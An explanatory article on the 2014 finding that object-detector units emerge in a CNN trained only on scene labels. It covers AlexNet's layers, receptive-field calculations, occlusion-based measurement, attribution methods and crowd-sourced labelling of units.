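# Object detector units in neural networks trained only on scene labels

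## Scene networks, object networks and the question about their units

An object detector unit is a part of an image-recognition network that responds selectively to one kind of object, such as a bed or a lamp. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, reported many such units in a network trained only to name scenes. Its training photographs had scene labels like "bedroom" and "street" but no object labels.

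By 2014 networks of this kind had overtaken older vision systems built on hand-designed features, but nobody could say with much confidence what their inner layers represented. The designer of a feature knows what it measures, but researchers have to work out what a learned feature measures after training. The scene network proved useful for studying this. Earlier work had found object units in a network trained without any labels, and Zhou and colleagues claimed that training on scenes yields many more of them.

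### Units, feature maps and layers

A convolutional neural network turns an image into a category name through a stack of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's numbers as its input. The arithmetic at any one point is simple. In the first layer of the network in the 2014 study, the input is a colour photograph of 227 by 227 pixels, with three numbers (red, green and blue) for each pixel. A filter in this layer is a block of 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, plus one further number called the bias. To apply the filter at one position, the program lays the block over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and the bias, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative:

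a(i, j) = max(0, w · x(i, j) + b)

Here x(i, j) is the patch at position (i, j), w the weights, b the bias and a(i, j) the filter's activation at that position. The program then shifts the block by four pixels and repeats the calculation. This gives (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions across and 55 down, and the 55 × 55 grid of activations is the filter's feature map for that photograph. High values mark the places where the patch matched the pattern in the weights.

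Each first-layer filter uses the same 364 numbers at all 3,025 positions. *Review of deep learning* gives this weight sharing as the main reason to use convolutional networks, since it reduces the number of weights to learn. For the 96 filters of the first layer, that number falls from more than 100 million to about 35,000. Sharing matters more here because a filter that responds to a lamp on the left of a photograph will respond to the same lamp on the right, so we can speak of a "lamp unit" without saying where the lamp is.

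A unit in this sense is one learned filter applied at every position. Some papers use "filter" or "neuron" for the same thing, while others use "neuron" for each position on each feature map. This is why the network described here can have 650,000 neurons but only 1,376 convolutional units.

Each filter in the second layer covers a patch of the first layer's feature maps instead of raw pixels, so its weights pick out combinations of first-layer patterns. Later layers build on these combinations. A pooling step follows some of the layers. It has no weights and shrinks the map by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. After the five convolutional layers come two fully connected layers, in which each unit takes in all the numbers from the layer below and outputs a single number. These outputs are no longer arranged by position in the image. A last layer gives each category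 a score.

This is the layout of AlexNet, the network with which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by object. Zhou and colleagues used it with these sizes:

| Layer | Kind | Units | Feature map of each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | convolution | 96 | 55 × 55 |
| pool1 | pooling | 96 | 27 × 27 |
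| conv2 | convolution | 256 | 27 × 27 |
| pool2 | pooling | 256 | 13 × 13 |
| conv3 | convolution | 384 | 13 × 13 |
| conv4 | convolution | 384 | 13 × 13 |
| conv5 | convolution | 256 | 13 × 13 |
| pool5 | pooling | 256 | 6 × 6 |
| fc6 | fully connected | 4,096 | single number |
| fc7 | fully connected | 4,096 | single number |

The weights start out random. During training, the program runs a labelled photograph through the layers, compares the category scores with the label, and works backwards through the network to find how a small change in each weight would reduce the error. It makes those changes and repeats the process over millions of photographs. The label is used only to score the network's final output. The procedure doesn't specify what a unit in conv5 should respond to, so a bed unit in a scene network needs explaining.

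### Two networks with one layout

Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with this layout that were trained on different photographs. ImageNet-CNN was trained on 1.3 million images in 1,000 object categories, and Places-CNN on 2.4 million images in 205 scene categories. Each was trained from scratch on its own dataset alone.

The scene photographs come from the Places database, which Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2014) introduced the same year in *Learning Deep Features for Scene Recognition using Places Database*. They suspected that scene recognition lagged behind object recognition because features learned from ImageNet did not suit the task. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) describe in *Places* how the photographs were collected and labeled. The category list came from SUN (Scene UNderstanding), an older dataset whose makers had searched the dictionary for words that name a place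 a person can be in. For each category, the Places team queried Google Images, Bing and Flickr, pairing the name with 696 adjectives such as "messy" and "sunny" to get varied pictures. Crowd workers then answered yes or no to whether each picture showed a given category, such as a cliff. After two rounds, some 7 million images had a scene label. The workers did not have to name or outline anything in the pictures, so whatever Places-CNN learned about objects such as beds came from one scene label per photograph.

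Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which a network's highest-scoring category is the labelled one. ImageNet-CNN reaches 57.4% on objects, where random guessing would give 0.1%, and Places-CNN reaches 50.0% on scenes, where guessing would give 0.5%. We can't use these figures to rank the networks because they come from different tests. Top-1 accuracy is also a harsh measure for scenes, because people may reasonably give the same place different names.

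A fairer comparison tests both networks on scenes. The researchers ran scene photographs through ImageNet-CNN and trained a linear classifier to name each scene from a weighted sum of the network's activations. It got 40.8% of the scene test right, nine points below Places-CNN. The gap is usually taken to show that scene data matter. The score is still high for activations from a network trained to tell objects apart, as one would expect if places differ largely in the objects they contain. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the activations also carry information about colour and texture. By October 2016, the best entry on the same test stood at 64.1%, as Zhou and colleagues record, and deeper networks trained on the same scenes had reached 55.5% and 58.9%.

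Places-CNN and ImageNet-CNN differ in more than the kind of label they were trained on. Places-CNN had about 12,000 training images per category, against roughly 1,300 for ImageNet-CNN, and far fewer categories. The photographs may also differ in variety. For the 88 scene categories that Places, ImageNet and SUN share, the Places team showed crowd workers pairs of images from all three collections and asked which pair looked most alike. The workers picked a Places pair 17% of the time and an ImageNet pair 33% of the time, so the Places images were more varied, at least for those categories. The kind of label is the obvious explanation for differences between the networks' units, but the amount and variety of the data could also have contributed.

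### Why scenes make the cleaner test

Zhou and colleagues point out that the parts of a face most useful to a face-recognition network might be quite different from the eyes, nose and mouth, which come to mind because people have words for them. A face has a rigid layout, with the bridge of the nose always between the eyes, so a unit that responds to the corner of an eye together with the bridge of the nose may work as well as a unit for the whole eye. Many ways of dividing the face into parts would give similar accuracy, and a researcher who finds a unit that detects an unfamiliar part has no standard to judge it by.

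A bedroom, by contrast, is made up of parts that have names, such as a bed, a lamp, a cabinet and walls. Their arrangement is also loose, since the lamp can stand on either side of the bed or across the room. A unit tuned to half a lamp and half a headboard would presumably seldom respond, whereas a unit tuned to lamps would be useful in bedrooms, living rooms and hotel lobbies. So if a scene network builds its categories out of parts, those parts ought to be objects that people can recognise. Zhou and colleagues say they believe this looseness is important, but they do not test it separately.

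Independent evidence supports treating objects as the parts of scenes. *Statistics of high-level scene context*, a study of photographs with hand-labelled objects, found that knowing which objects a picture contains is enough to sort scenes into everyday categories such as kitchen and office. This does not show that objects are necessary for the task, so a network trained only to predict scene labels could have learned to use other cues.

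By 2014, vision researchers had proposed several ways to represent a scene. One was texture, the look of surfaces such as foliage or brick. Another was overall layout, as captured by a descriptor called GIST. Anderson, Graf and colleagues (2021) explain in *Category systems for real-world scenes* that a program lays a coarse grid, usually four by four, over the image and records how strongly edges of different orientations and sizes are present in each cell. Researchers can use this record to predict how open or natural people will judge a scene to be, and use those judgements to predict whether it is a beach or a forest, without identifying any objects. In a third approach, the bag of visual words, a program cuts the image into small patches, matches each one to a set of typical patches, and counts the matches while ignoring where they occurred. Zhou and colleagues also mention part-based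 models and Object Bank, a hand-built system that describes an image by the output of ready-made object detectors.

Which cue works best depends on the categories. Anderson and colleagues note that the layout model was designed for eight broad classes of scene, and that objects seem to help people more with fine distinctions than with coarse ones. Places-CNN had to distinguish 205 categories, many of them narrow, so its task favoured objects. But objects are not enough to distinguish every scene. Zeng, Liao and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Deep Learning for Scene Classification*, that archives, bookstores and libraries look alike in both their general layout and their neat rows of objects.

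Zhou and colleagues reason that because a convolutional network could learn any of these representations, finding recognisable objects in its inner layers leaves little doubt about which one it learned. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a layer of 256 units can contain both bed units and carpet-texture units, so finding bed units does not rule out texture units. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this later in the paper.

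### The view that the code is distributed

In 2014, researchers did not expect single units to mean much. Two papers on networks trained with ImageNet had concluded that such networks represent objects with a distributed code, in which a single unit provides little information and only a group of units together identifies the object.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, challenged the standard method of interpreting a unit, which was to collect the images that activate it most and see what they have in common. If φ(x) is the list of all activations in a layer for an input image x, the top images for unit i are those with the largest ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where eᵢ is a vector with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random vector v, which ranks images by a random weighted sum of all the units' activations. The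 top images looked just as coherent as those for single units. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left, and AlexNet gave similar results on photographs. They inferred that the information lies in the space of activations as a whole, and that single units are no more meaningful than other directions in that space.

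The experiment relies on looking at short rows of images, and a viewer looking for a common theme in ten pictures can often find one. It shows that the standard method was too lenient to distinguish single units from mixtures of units, but not that the units are no better. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites later measurements in which single units matched meaningful concepts more closely than random directions did.

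Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, set a stricter test. They observed that even if the ten strongest images for a unit are all cats, this does not show how the unit responds to every other cat. They borrowed the term "grandmother cell" from neuroscience, where it means a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one very specific thing, such as one's grandmother's face. A grandmother cell for cats would fire strongly on all cats and on nothing else. They measured how well each of the 256 conv5 units in an ImageNet-trained AlexNet could, alone, separate the objects of one class from those of the others, over 20 everyday classes. Only the bicycle, person, car and cat classes had units that came close to being grandmother cells.

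They then asked how many units a class needs. For each class they trained a linear classifier on all 256 units, ranked the units by the size of their weights, and retrained on the top one, two, three, five and so on. To reach 90% of the full performance, "person" took 15 units and "cat" 20, but most classes took 30 to 40 or more, and "cow" and "sofa" took 100 each. These counts are probably overestimates, because ranking by weight may not find the smallest sufficient group. Even so, it is hard to argue from them that a network of this kind stores each object in its own unit. For "person", however, a single unit gave half of the full performance.

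A bed unit in Places-CNN contradicts this less than it seems to. Agrawal and colleagues studied a network trained to name objects and looked for units that identify objects, which are roughly at the level of the network's labels. In a scene network, objects lie one level below the labels, so no single unit needs to identify a bedroom. A bed unit, a lamp unit and a wall unit do it together, and the lamp unit also helps identify other rooms. Zhou and colleagues accordingly describe objects as a distributed code for scenes. Scene categories can be spread over many units even when each of those units represents something with a name.

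The distributed view has lasted in a changed form. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains that many units respond to several unrelated things, and that when no single unit corresponds to a feature, researchers can often find a mixture of units, or a direction in the space of activations, that does. On one account, called superposition, a network represents more features than it has units, so the features have to overlap. A unit with a clear object label would then be a fortunate case, and researchers would have to measure how common such units are.

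### Which images activate each network most

Before examining single units, Zhou and colleagues checked whether the two networks respond most strongly to different images. They ran 100,000 photographs from the ImageNet test set and 108,000 from SUN through both networks. For each layer, they summed the activations over all positions and kept the 100 images with the highest totals. If a layer responded equally to both sources, about 48 of its 100 images would come from ImageNet.

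In pool2 the ImageNet share was 55% for ImageNet-CNN and 47% for Places-CNN. With samples of 100 images, neither figure is clearly different from 48%. The early layers of both networks respond to similar images, which fits the common finding that such layers detect edges, colours and simple patterns found in any photograph. The networks diverge from conv4 upwards, and by fc7 the shares are 78% for ImageNet-CNN and 24% for Places-CNN.

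So the training task mainly changes the later layers. The result does not show what those layers respond to. ImageNet photographs tend to show one large object near the middle, while SUN photographs tend to show a whole room or landscape, and each network may just respond more strongly to the style of picture it was trained on. A total over a whole layer also hides what the individual units do. The total for bedroom photographs in Places-CNN would be the same whether one unit responds to beds or many units each respond a little to soft textures and indoor light.

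## Measuring which part of an image drives a unit

To tell whether a unit responds to the bed or to the whole bedroom, a researcher has to know which pixels affect its activation. The network's architecture determines the largest region of the image that can affect the unit, which can be calculated by hand. Some pixels in that region matter far more than others, and finding them requires an experiment on the trained network.

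### The theoretical receptive field

A conv1 activation depends only on the 11 × 11 pixels under its filter. A pool1 activation is the largest of nine conv1 activations in a 3 × 3 block, so it depends on every pixel under any of the nine. Neighbouring conv1 patches lie 4 pixels apart, so three in a row span 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels. This 19 × 19 square is the theoretical receptive field at pool1, and changing a pixel outside it cannot change the activation.

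Every later layer repeats the step. If a layer's filter is k positions wide, and neighbouring positions in the layer below lie j pixels apart in the photograph, the field grows by (k − 1) × j pixels. The spacing j starts at 1, and each layer multiplies it by its stride, the number of positions its filter moves at a time. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, combine the steps into one formula for the field size r after L layers:

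r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁, summed over l = 1 to L

Here kₗ is the filter width of layer l and the s terms are the strides of the layers below it. In AlexNet, conv1 has a stride of 4, the pooling layers have a stride of 2, and the other convolutions have a stride of 1:

| Layer | Filter width k | Spacing j of the layer below (pixels) | Growth (k − 1) × j | Theoretical field r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
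| conv1 | 11 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| pool1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| conv2 | 5 | 8 | 32 | 51 |
| pool2 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 67 |
| conv3 | 3 | 16 | 32 | 99 |
| conv4 | 3 | 16 | 32 | 131 |
| conv5 | 3 | 16 | 32 | 163 |
| pool5 | 3 | 16 | 32 | 195 |

Long, Zhang and Darrell list the same sizes in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014), which Zhou and colleagues cite for the calculation. Small changes in network design alter the result. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) gives 167 pixels for pool5 in an AlexNet-type network, which matches the formula if the pooling blocks are two positions wide instead of three.

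The theoretical receptive field of a single pool5 activation is 195 × 195 pixels, or 74% of a 227 × 227 image. In a photo of a bedroom, it can contain the bed, the lamp, the window and most of the walls, so it does little to show which of them the unit responds to.

### Covering the photograph piece by piece

Zhou and colleagues expected the pixels that affect a unit in practice to fill only part of its receptive field. An earlier experiment by Long and colleagues gave some support for this. They cut photographs into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and replaced each one with an average of the squares whose activations matched it best, drawn from a database of at least a million. The tyres of a bicycle and the eyes and nose of a cat reappeared in the right places, whereas the result would have been a jumble if the activations had mixed everything in their large receptive fields evenly.

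To measure this smaller area, the empirical receptive field, Zhou and colleagues covered parts of photographs and recorded what happened to the activation. For one unit the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run about 200,000 scene and object photographs through the network and keep the K photographs that activate the unit most.
2. Cover a spot on one of these photographs with a randomised patch of 11 × 11 pixels, run the altered copy through the network, and record how much the activation changes.
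3. Repeat this with the patch at every position on a grid with steps of 3 pixels. The changes, laid out by patch position, form the photograph's discrepancy map.
4. Shift the map so that the place where the unit had its peak activation lies at the centre.
5. Do the same for the other photographs and average the centred maps.

In symbols, let a(x) be the unit's activation for photograph x, and let xₚ be the copy with a patch at position p. The discrepancy map is

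d(p) = a(x) − a(xₚ)

and the averaged field, at a displacement q from the peak, is

F(q) = (1/K) · Σ dᵢ(cᵢ + q), summed over the K photographs

where cᵢ is the peak position in photograph i. Centring matters because the lamp may stand on the left in one photograph and on the right in the next, and without it the average would spread across the whole picture.

On a photograph 227 pixels square, an 11-pixel patch moving in steps of 3 has (227 − 11)/3 + 1 = 73 positions across and 73 down. This produces 5,329 altered copies, consistent with the figure of about 5,000 that Zhou and colleagues give. They do not state K, the number of photographs used, but even ten would need more than 53,000 passes through the network per unit.

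The maps can be centred only as precisely as the unit's grid of positions allows. Pool5 positions are 32 pixels apart, and the conv5 activation that supplied the maximum can be 16 pixels to either side of the pool5 position's centre. Some of the width of an averaged pool5 field may therefore come from slightly misaligned maps.

### The measured sizes

Zhou and colleagues treat each field as a square and report its side length in pixels. The ± figures are presumably the spread across the units in a layer. The last column is calculated from their numbers.

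| Layer | Theoretical | Places-CNN, measured | ImageNet-CNN, measured | Share of theoretical area (Places-CNN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 88% |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 | 31% |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 | 28% |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 | 21% |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 | 14% |

A typical pool5 receptive field in Places-CNN covers about a tenth of the photograph, roughly the size of a lamp or a person in a picture of a room and far too small to cover the room itself. Field sizes vary widely. A field one standard deviation below the average is 52 pixels wide and covers 5% of the picture, while one standard deviation above is 92 pixels wide and covers 16%.

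The two networks have nearly identical fields at every layer, although one was trained on scenes and the other on objects, so field size can't explain any difference in what their units respond to. Later theory also gives a reason to expect small fields in almost any network of this kind, so small fields alone don't show that a network has learned objects.

In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) studied how much a tiny change in each pixel alters an activation several layers up. For a single row of pixels and two layers of filters, each three wide and with every weight equal to one, the activation depends on five pixels. Their influences are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, the number of routes from each pixel to the activation. Each further layer adds more routes through the middle, and the profile of influences approaches a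 bell curve for the same reason that the distribution of the total of many dice does.

With n layers of equal weights and filter width k, the standard deviation of that curve is √(n(k² − 1)/12). It grows with the square root of depth, while the theoretical field grows linearly. After twenty layers with k = 3, the theoretical field is 41 pixels wide and the standard deviation is 3.7 pixels, so about 95% of the influence along the row falls within the middle 15 pixels. Luo and colleagues extend the result to random weights and, under some simplifying assumptions, to networks that replace negative values with zero, as AlexNet does. In their simulations, the width grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

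So an untrained network already has small effective fields. Training seems to enlarge them. In a deeper network that Luo and colleagues trained to outline the parts of street scenes, the effective field grew from about 100 to about 150 pixels across, out of a theoretical 505. The final width is 30% of the theoretical one, not far from the 37% that Zhou and colleagues measured at pool5 by a different method. Zhou and colleagues report no sizes for an untrained AlexNet, so their results don't show how much of the 72-pixel width at pool5 comes from learning.

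The percentages Zhou and colleagues report also depend on the cut-off used to define the field's edge, because influence fades gradually with distance from the centre. They don't state their cut-off. Luo and colleagues count pixels whose influence is at least about 5% of the central value. For a bell-shaped field, raising that cut-off to half the central value would shrink the area to less than a quarter. The figure of 14% is therefore rough, though the steady fall from pool1 to pool5 should hold for any cut-off that is the same for all layers.

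### Cutting out the region

A unit's receptive field gives the size of the image area that drives one activation, and its feature map shows where in a photograph the activations are high. Zhou and colleagues use both to isolate the part of a photograph that drives the unit. They take each position on the feature map where the activation exceeds a threshold and mark the receptive field around the matching point in the photograph. They can then show only the marked area to the crowd workers who name the unit.

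Suppose a bed unit in pool5 has a measured receptive field of 72 by 72 pixels and passes its threshold at two horizontally adjacent positions. The positions are 32 pixels apart, so the visible region is 104 pixels wide and 72 high. With the theoretical receptive field instead, a single active position could expose most of the room, and a worker could not tell a bed unit from a bedroom unit.

Using an averaged field also saves computation. Once the field is known, each new photograph needs only one pass, whereas making a discrepancy map for it would take another 5,329. That map would follow the bed in the photograph more closely. The outline from the averaged field can't follow the object's edge, because its shape comes from a coarse grid and a field that is the same in every picture.

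### Other ways to locate a response

The best-known method at the time, from Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), traced a single activation back to the pixels. They set every other activation in its layer to zero, then reversed the layers one at a time. At a pooling layer, they put each value back where the maximum had been, which they had recorded during the forward pass. They then replaced negative values with zero and applied the layer's filters in flipped form. This "deconvolution" produces a faint image of the structures that caused the activation. It can show what a unit responds to when the photographs alone mislead. For example, the top nine image patches for one layer-5 unit appeared to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the unit responded to grass in the background.

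Zeiler and Fergus had also used a covering test, with a grey square, to check their reconstructions. When the square hid the region that appeared in the reconstruction, the unit's total activation dropped sharply. Zhou and colleagues made covering their main method because they considered it simpler than deconvolution and easy to extend to any convolutional network. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) supports the second reason. It reports that deconvolution failed to give sharp, recognisable images for the higher layers of a network without max pooling, which has no recorded positions to restore. Covering only requires running the network and reading an activation. Deconvolution takes much less computation, with one backward pass per activation, but a person still has to interpret the picture it produces.

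Later work by some of the same researchers mostly replaced both methods with a simpler one. A program enlarges the unit's feature map to the size of the photograph, interpolating between grid points, and keeps the area where the values exceed a threshold. *Network Dissection* (2017) set each unit's threshold so that 0.5% of its activations, over all positions and all photographs, exceeded it. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used the top 1%. Because a unit's threshold is the same for every photograph, one photograph may have a large active region and another none. The method takes one pass through the network per photograph, so researchers can use it on thousands of labelled images.

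Enlarging the feature map relies on the pixels responsible for an activation lying directly beneath it. *Network Dissection* places each grid value at the centre of its receptive field, which gets the location right on average, but the pixels that matter may lie elsewhere in the field. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested this on networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with stored examples. They drew a box around the strongest area of an enlarged map and altered only pixels outside the box. In one example, the activation inside fell by 75%. They had searched for the most damaging alteration, so this is closer to a worst case than to ordinary behaviour, but it shows that the highlighted area need not contain everything the activation depends on.

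The gap can be wider in newer designs. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied a vision transformer, in which every position can draw on the whole image. They used a second network to split its activations into features, then traced each feature's peak back to the image patches that caused it. A feature they call "Despair" peaked on a patch of bare floor, but spilled pills elsewhere in the picture caused the activation. They checked 100 features in each layer by hand and found almost no such mismatches in the early layers and about 14% in layer 22. When they started from a blank image and put patches back one by one, the patches chosen by tracing restored the feature's activation faster than the patches where it was most active.

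In AlexNet the architecture limits the mismatch, since nothing outside the 195-pixel square can affect the unit. Many later convolutional networks have no such limit in practice. Araujo and colleagues calculate theoretical fields of 483 pixels for one ResNet and 3,039 for one version of Inception, both larger than the networks' usual input images. A measured field is therefore more useful for these networks than it was for AlexNet.

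### Weak points of the covering method

An 11 × 11 patch hides about 0.2% of the photograph, which can be too little to reveal a part's effect. Suppose a bed unit has an activation of 10 whenever either the headboard or the pillows are visible, and 0 when both are hidden. Covering one at a time changes nothing, so the discrepancy map shows no effect for either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that this method measures a patch's effect only when the rest of the picture is intact, and ignores all other combinations of hidden and visible parts. Averaging a part's effect over all the combinations gives its Shapley value, which would be 5 for the headboard and 5 for the pillows. Pool5 also has some redundancy, because each unit keeps the largest of nine conv5 activations. If a patch reduces the largest below the second largest, pool5 outputs the second largest instead, so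 its value falls by less than the conv5 activation did.

Larger patches hide more but blur the map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tested squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide, using the score for "tiger cat", and chose 35 pixels as the best compromise between sharpness and smoothness. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) found the same trade-off in a related method, where large covered areas gave coarse maps and very small ones gave noisy maps. Zhou and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging over K photographs and by overlapping the patches, so that about 13 of them cover each pixel away from the edges. They report results for only one patch size. At pool1 the patch is more than half as wide as the field, so the 17.8 pixels measured there is not very informative. One remedy is to use several sizes, as *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*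 (2026) does by covering images with squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels centred on every pixel in turn. This takes about two hours per image for 60 networks.

The patch also adds edges and random colours to the picture, a pattern absent from the network's training images that may itself change an activation. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, report that a black rectangle over part of the farmland in a satellite photograph raised a network's score for farmland from 0.90 to 0.99. They attribute the rise to both the black filling and the amount of farmland left in view, and expect the second problem to be milder in everyday photographs, where objects have distinctive parts.

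*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) studies how covering parts of an image distorts the output of medical networks. In one brain scan, blacking out irrelevant areas changed the network's answer from "tumour" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. The distortion depends strongly on how much of the image is covered, which favours the method of Zhou and colleagues, who hid very little at a time. Sridhar and colleagues correct the distortion with little computation by fitting a linear adjustment to the network's class scores, but this correction does not apply directly to the activations of inner units.

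Filling the hole with plausible content can put the object back. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) describes a program that was meant to replace three rose hips with background but painted new rose hips, guided by traces of the originals at the edge of the hole. Enlarging the hole solved the problem. Another option is to average over many plausible fillings, which requires a good statistical model of images. A small random patch is cruder, but it cannot restore the object it hides.

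Averaging the discrepancy maps introduces an error that a better patch would not remove. The top photographs for a person unit may include a standing figure, a seated one and a face in close-up. Their maps have different shapes, and the average is a rounded blob that fits none of them. A 72-pixel square may then cut off part of a large object and include background around a small one. The individual maps could be used to check this, and reporting the spread of sizes within each unit would have been more useful than a single square.

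Finally, the field describes only how the unit responds to its top photographs, a limit that Agrawal and colleagues had already pointed out. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) notes that these may show just one of several kinds of feature that activate the unit, so a lamp unit's weaker response to round windows may never be measured. Neuroscientists face a similar problem, because many neurons in the monkey visual system fall below their resting rate when particular things are in view. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) therefore ran 1.2 million photographs through a model of these neurons and collected both the strongest and the weakest responses. The strongest images alone would have captured half of what such a neuron encodes. A unit in AlexNet cannot go below zero, so the comparison is loose, but things that suppress its activation are also rare in the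 photographs that activate it most. The crowd workers who named the units saw regions cut from those same photographs.

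## Asking people what each unit responds to

Zhou and colleagues could now cut out the part of a photograph that activates a unit, but someone still had to identify what that part showed. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments, because they expected outsiders to label the units with less bias than the people who had built the experiment.

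For each unit, a worker saw the 60 photographs that activated it most, cut down to the active regions, and did three things:

1. Type the theme the images share, in any words, such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines".
2. Mark the images that do not fit the theme.
3. Put the theme in one of six groups, running from low-level to high-level: simple elements and colours (horizontal lines, blue), materials and textures (wood, a square grid), regions and surfaces (road, grass), object parts (head, leg), objects (car, person), and scenes (kitchen, corridor).

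Workers could submit their answers only if they had marked three planted images as misfits. The unit's scores for these images were strongly negative, presumably before negative totals are set to zero, so the images should have looked out of place. This check catches workers who click through without looking, but not careful workers who pick a poor name, because the planted images would look out of place under almost any name.

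Three workers independently described each unit in a short phrase and stated how confident they were, according to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), which reused the descriptions from Zhou and colleagues' earlier paper. The earlier paper does not give the number of workers per unit. Zhou, Bau and colleagues labelled each unit with the most common phrase, or with the most confident worker's phrase if all three differed.

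### Precision and the 75% cut-off

A unit's precision is the share of its images that fit the worker's theme. If a worker calls a unit "lamp" and marks 10 of its 60 images as misfits, the precision is 50/60, or about 83%. Zhou and colleagues counted only units with a precision above 75%, or at least 46 of the 60 images, when they compared the kinds of theme found in each layer. About 60% of the units in each layer met this threshold, which is roughly 150 of the 256 units in pool5.

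The same person names the unit and counts the images that don't fit the name, and a broad name excludes fewer images than a narrow one. Calling a unit "furniture" instead of "bed" could make a dozen pictures of sofas count as fitting. High precision therefore shows that some description covers most of the top images, but not that the unit responds to one kind of object.

A second weakness is that the task, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, gave workers no way to say that a unit had no theme. Szegedy and colleagues found that even random mixtures of units had coherent-looking top images. A stricter design would have included some of these mixtures among the real units to see how often they scored above 75%. Zhou, Bau and colleagues, for example, mixed the conv5 units of Places-CNN at random and picked the mixture that best detected heads. Its top images looked highly consistent, but over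 a whole labelled dataset it matched heads less well than the best single unit did.

### What the workers found in each layer

In both networks, units for simple elements and colours are most common in pool1 and pool2, and units for objects and scenes are most common in conv4 and pool5. Zhou and colleagues found more units for simple elements, colours and object parts in ImageNet-CNN, with the largest share of part units around conv4, and more units for objects and scenes in Places-CNN.

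Zhou, Bau and colleagues give counts for the scene network. They asked raters whether each unit's description was valid, which is a different test from the 75% cut-off. They sorted the units that passed into slightly different groups. The last row of the table shows how often a second set of raters accepted the descriptions.

| Places-CNN | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
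| Units with a valid description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Object part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Accepted by second raters | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |

From conv1 to conv5, the share of described units that people labelled as responding to colours gradually falls from 63% to 6%, while the share labelled as responding to objects rises from 4% to 59%. By conv3, people already named an object for more than a quarter of all units.

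Some of the names in the lower layers are hard to believe. A conv2 activation depends on at most 51 × 51 pixels, yet the raters labeled 22 conv2 units as responding to objects and four as responding to scenes. People looking at a small patch of brown stripes may well write down what they imagine it belongs to. The second raters accepted 68% of the object descriptions and 25% of the scene descriptions in conv2, compared with 90% and 81% in conv5. Most of the claims about object detectors rest on the conv5 labels, which are more reliable by this measure.

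The contrast between objects in one network and object parts in the other may come partly from how the photographs are framed, and not only from what the networks learned. A dog that fills an ImageNet photograph is much larger than a typical 72-pixel field, so a worker might see only its head and file the unit under object parts, while a lamp across a bedroom fits inside the same field and counts as an object. The later layers of ImageNet-CNN respond most strongly to ImageNet photographs, so workers would have seen more of these close-ups when labeling its units. Zhou and colleagues do not test this explanation, and it can't account for the whole difference, because something in the scene network's training still had to produce its object units.

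### Free text and fixed vocabularies

Zhou and colleagues let workers answer in free text because a fixed list of answers might have missed interesting properties of the units that nobody had thought to include.

The workers' answers are hard to count. One worker may write "sofa" and another "couch", and the network then seems to have two kinds of detector unless someone merges the words. Workers also describe things at different levels, so "table lamp", "lamp" and "light" could all refer to the same unit. Before Zhou and colleagues could compare the units with the outlined objects in SUN, they had to match the workers' tags to SUN's categories by hand. This relied on the researchers' own judgement, which the procedure was meant to avoid, and if they matched tags too generously, they would count some units as object detectors on doubtful evidence.

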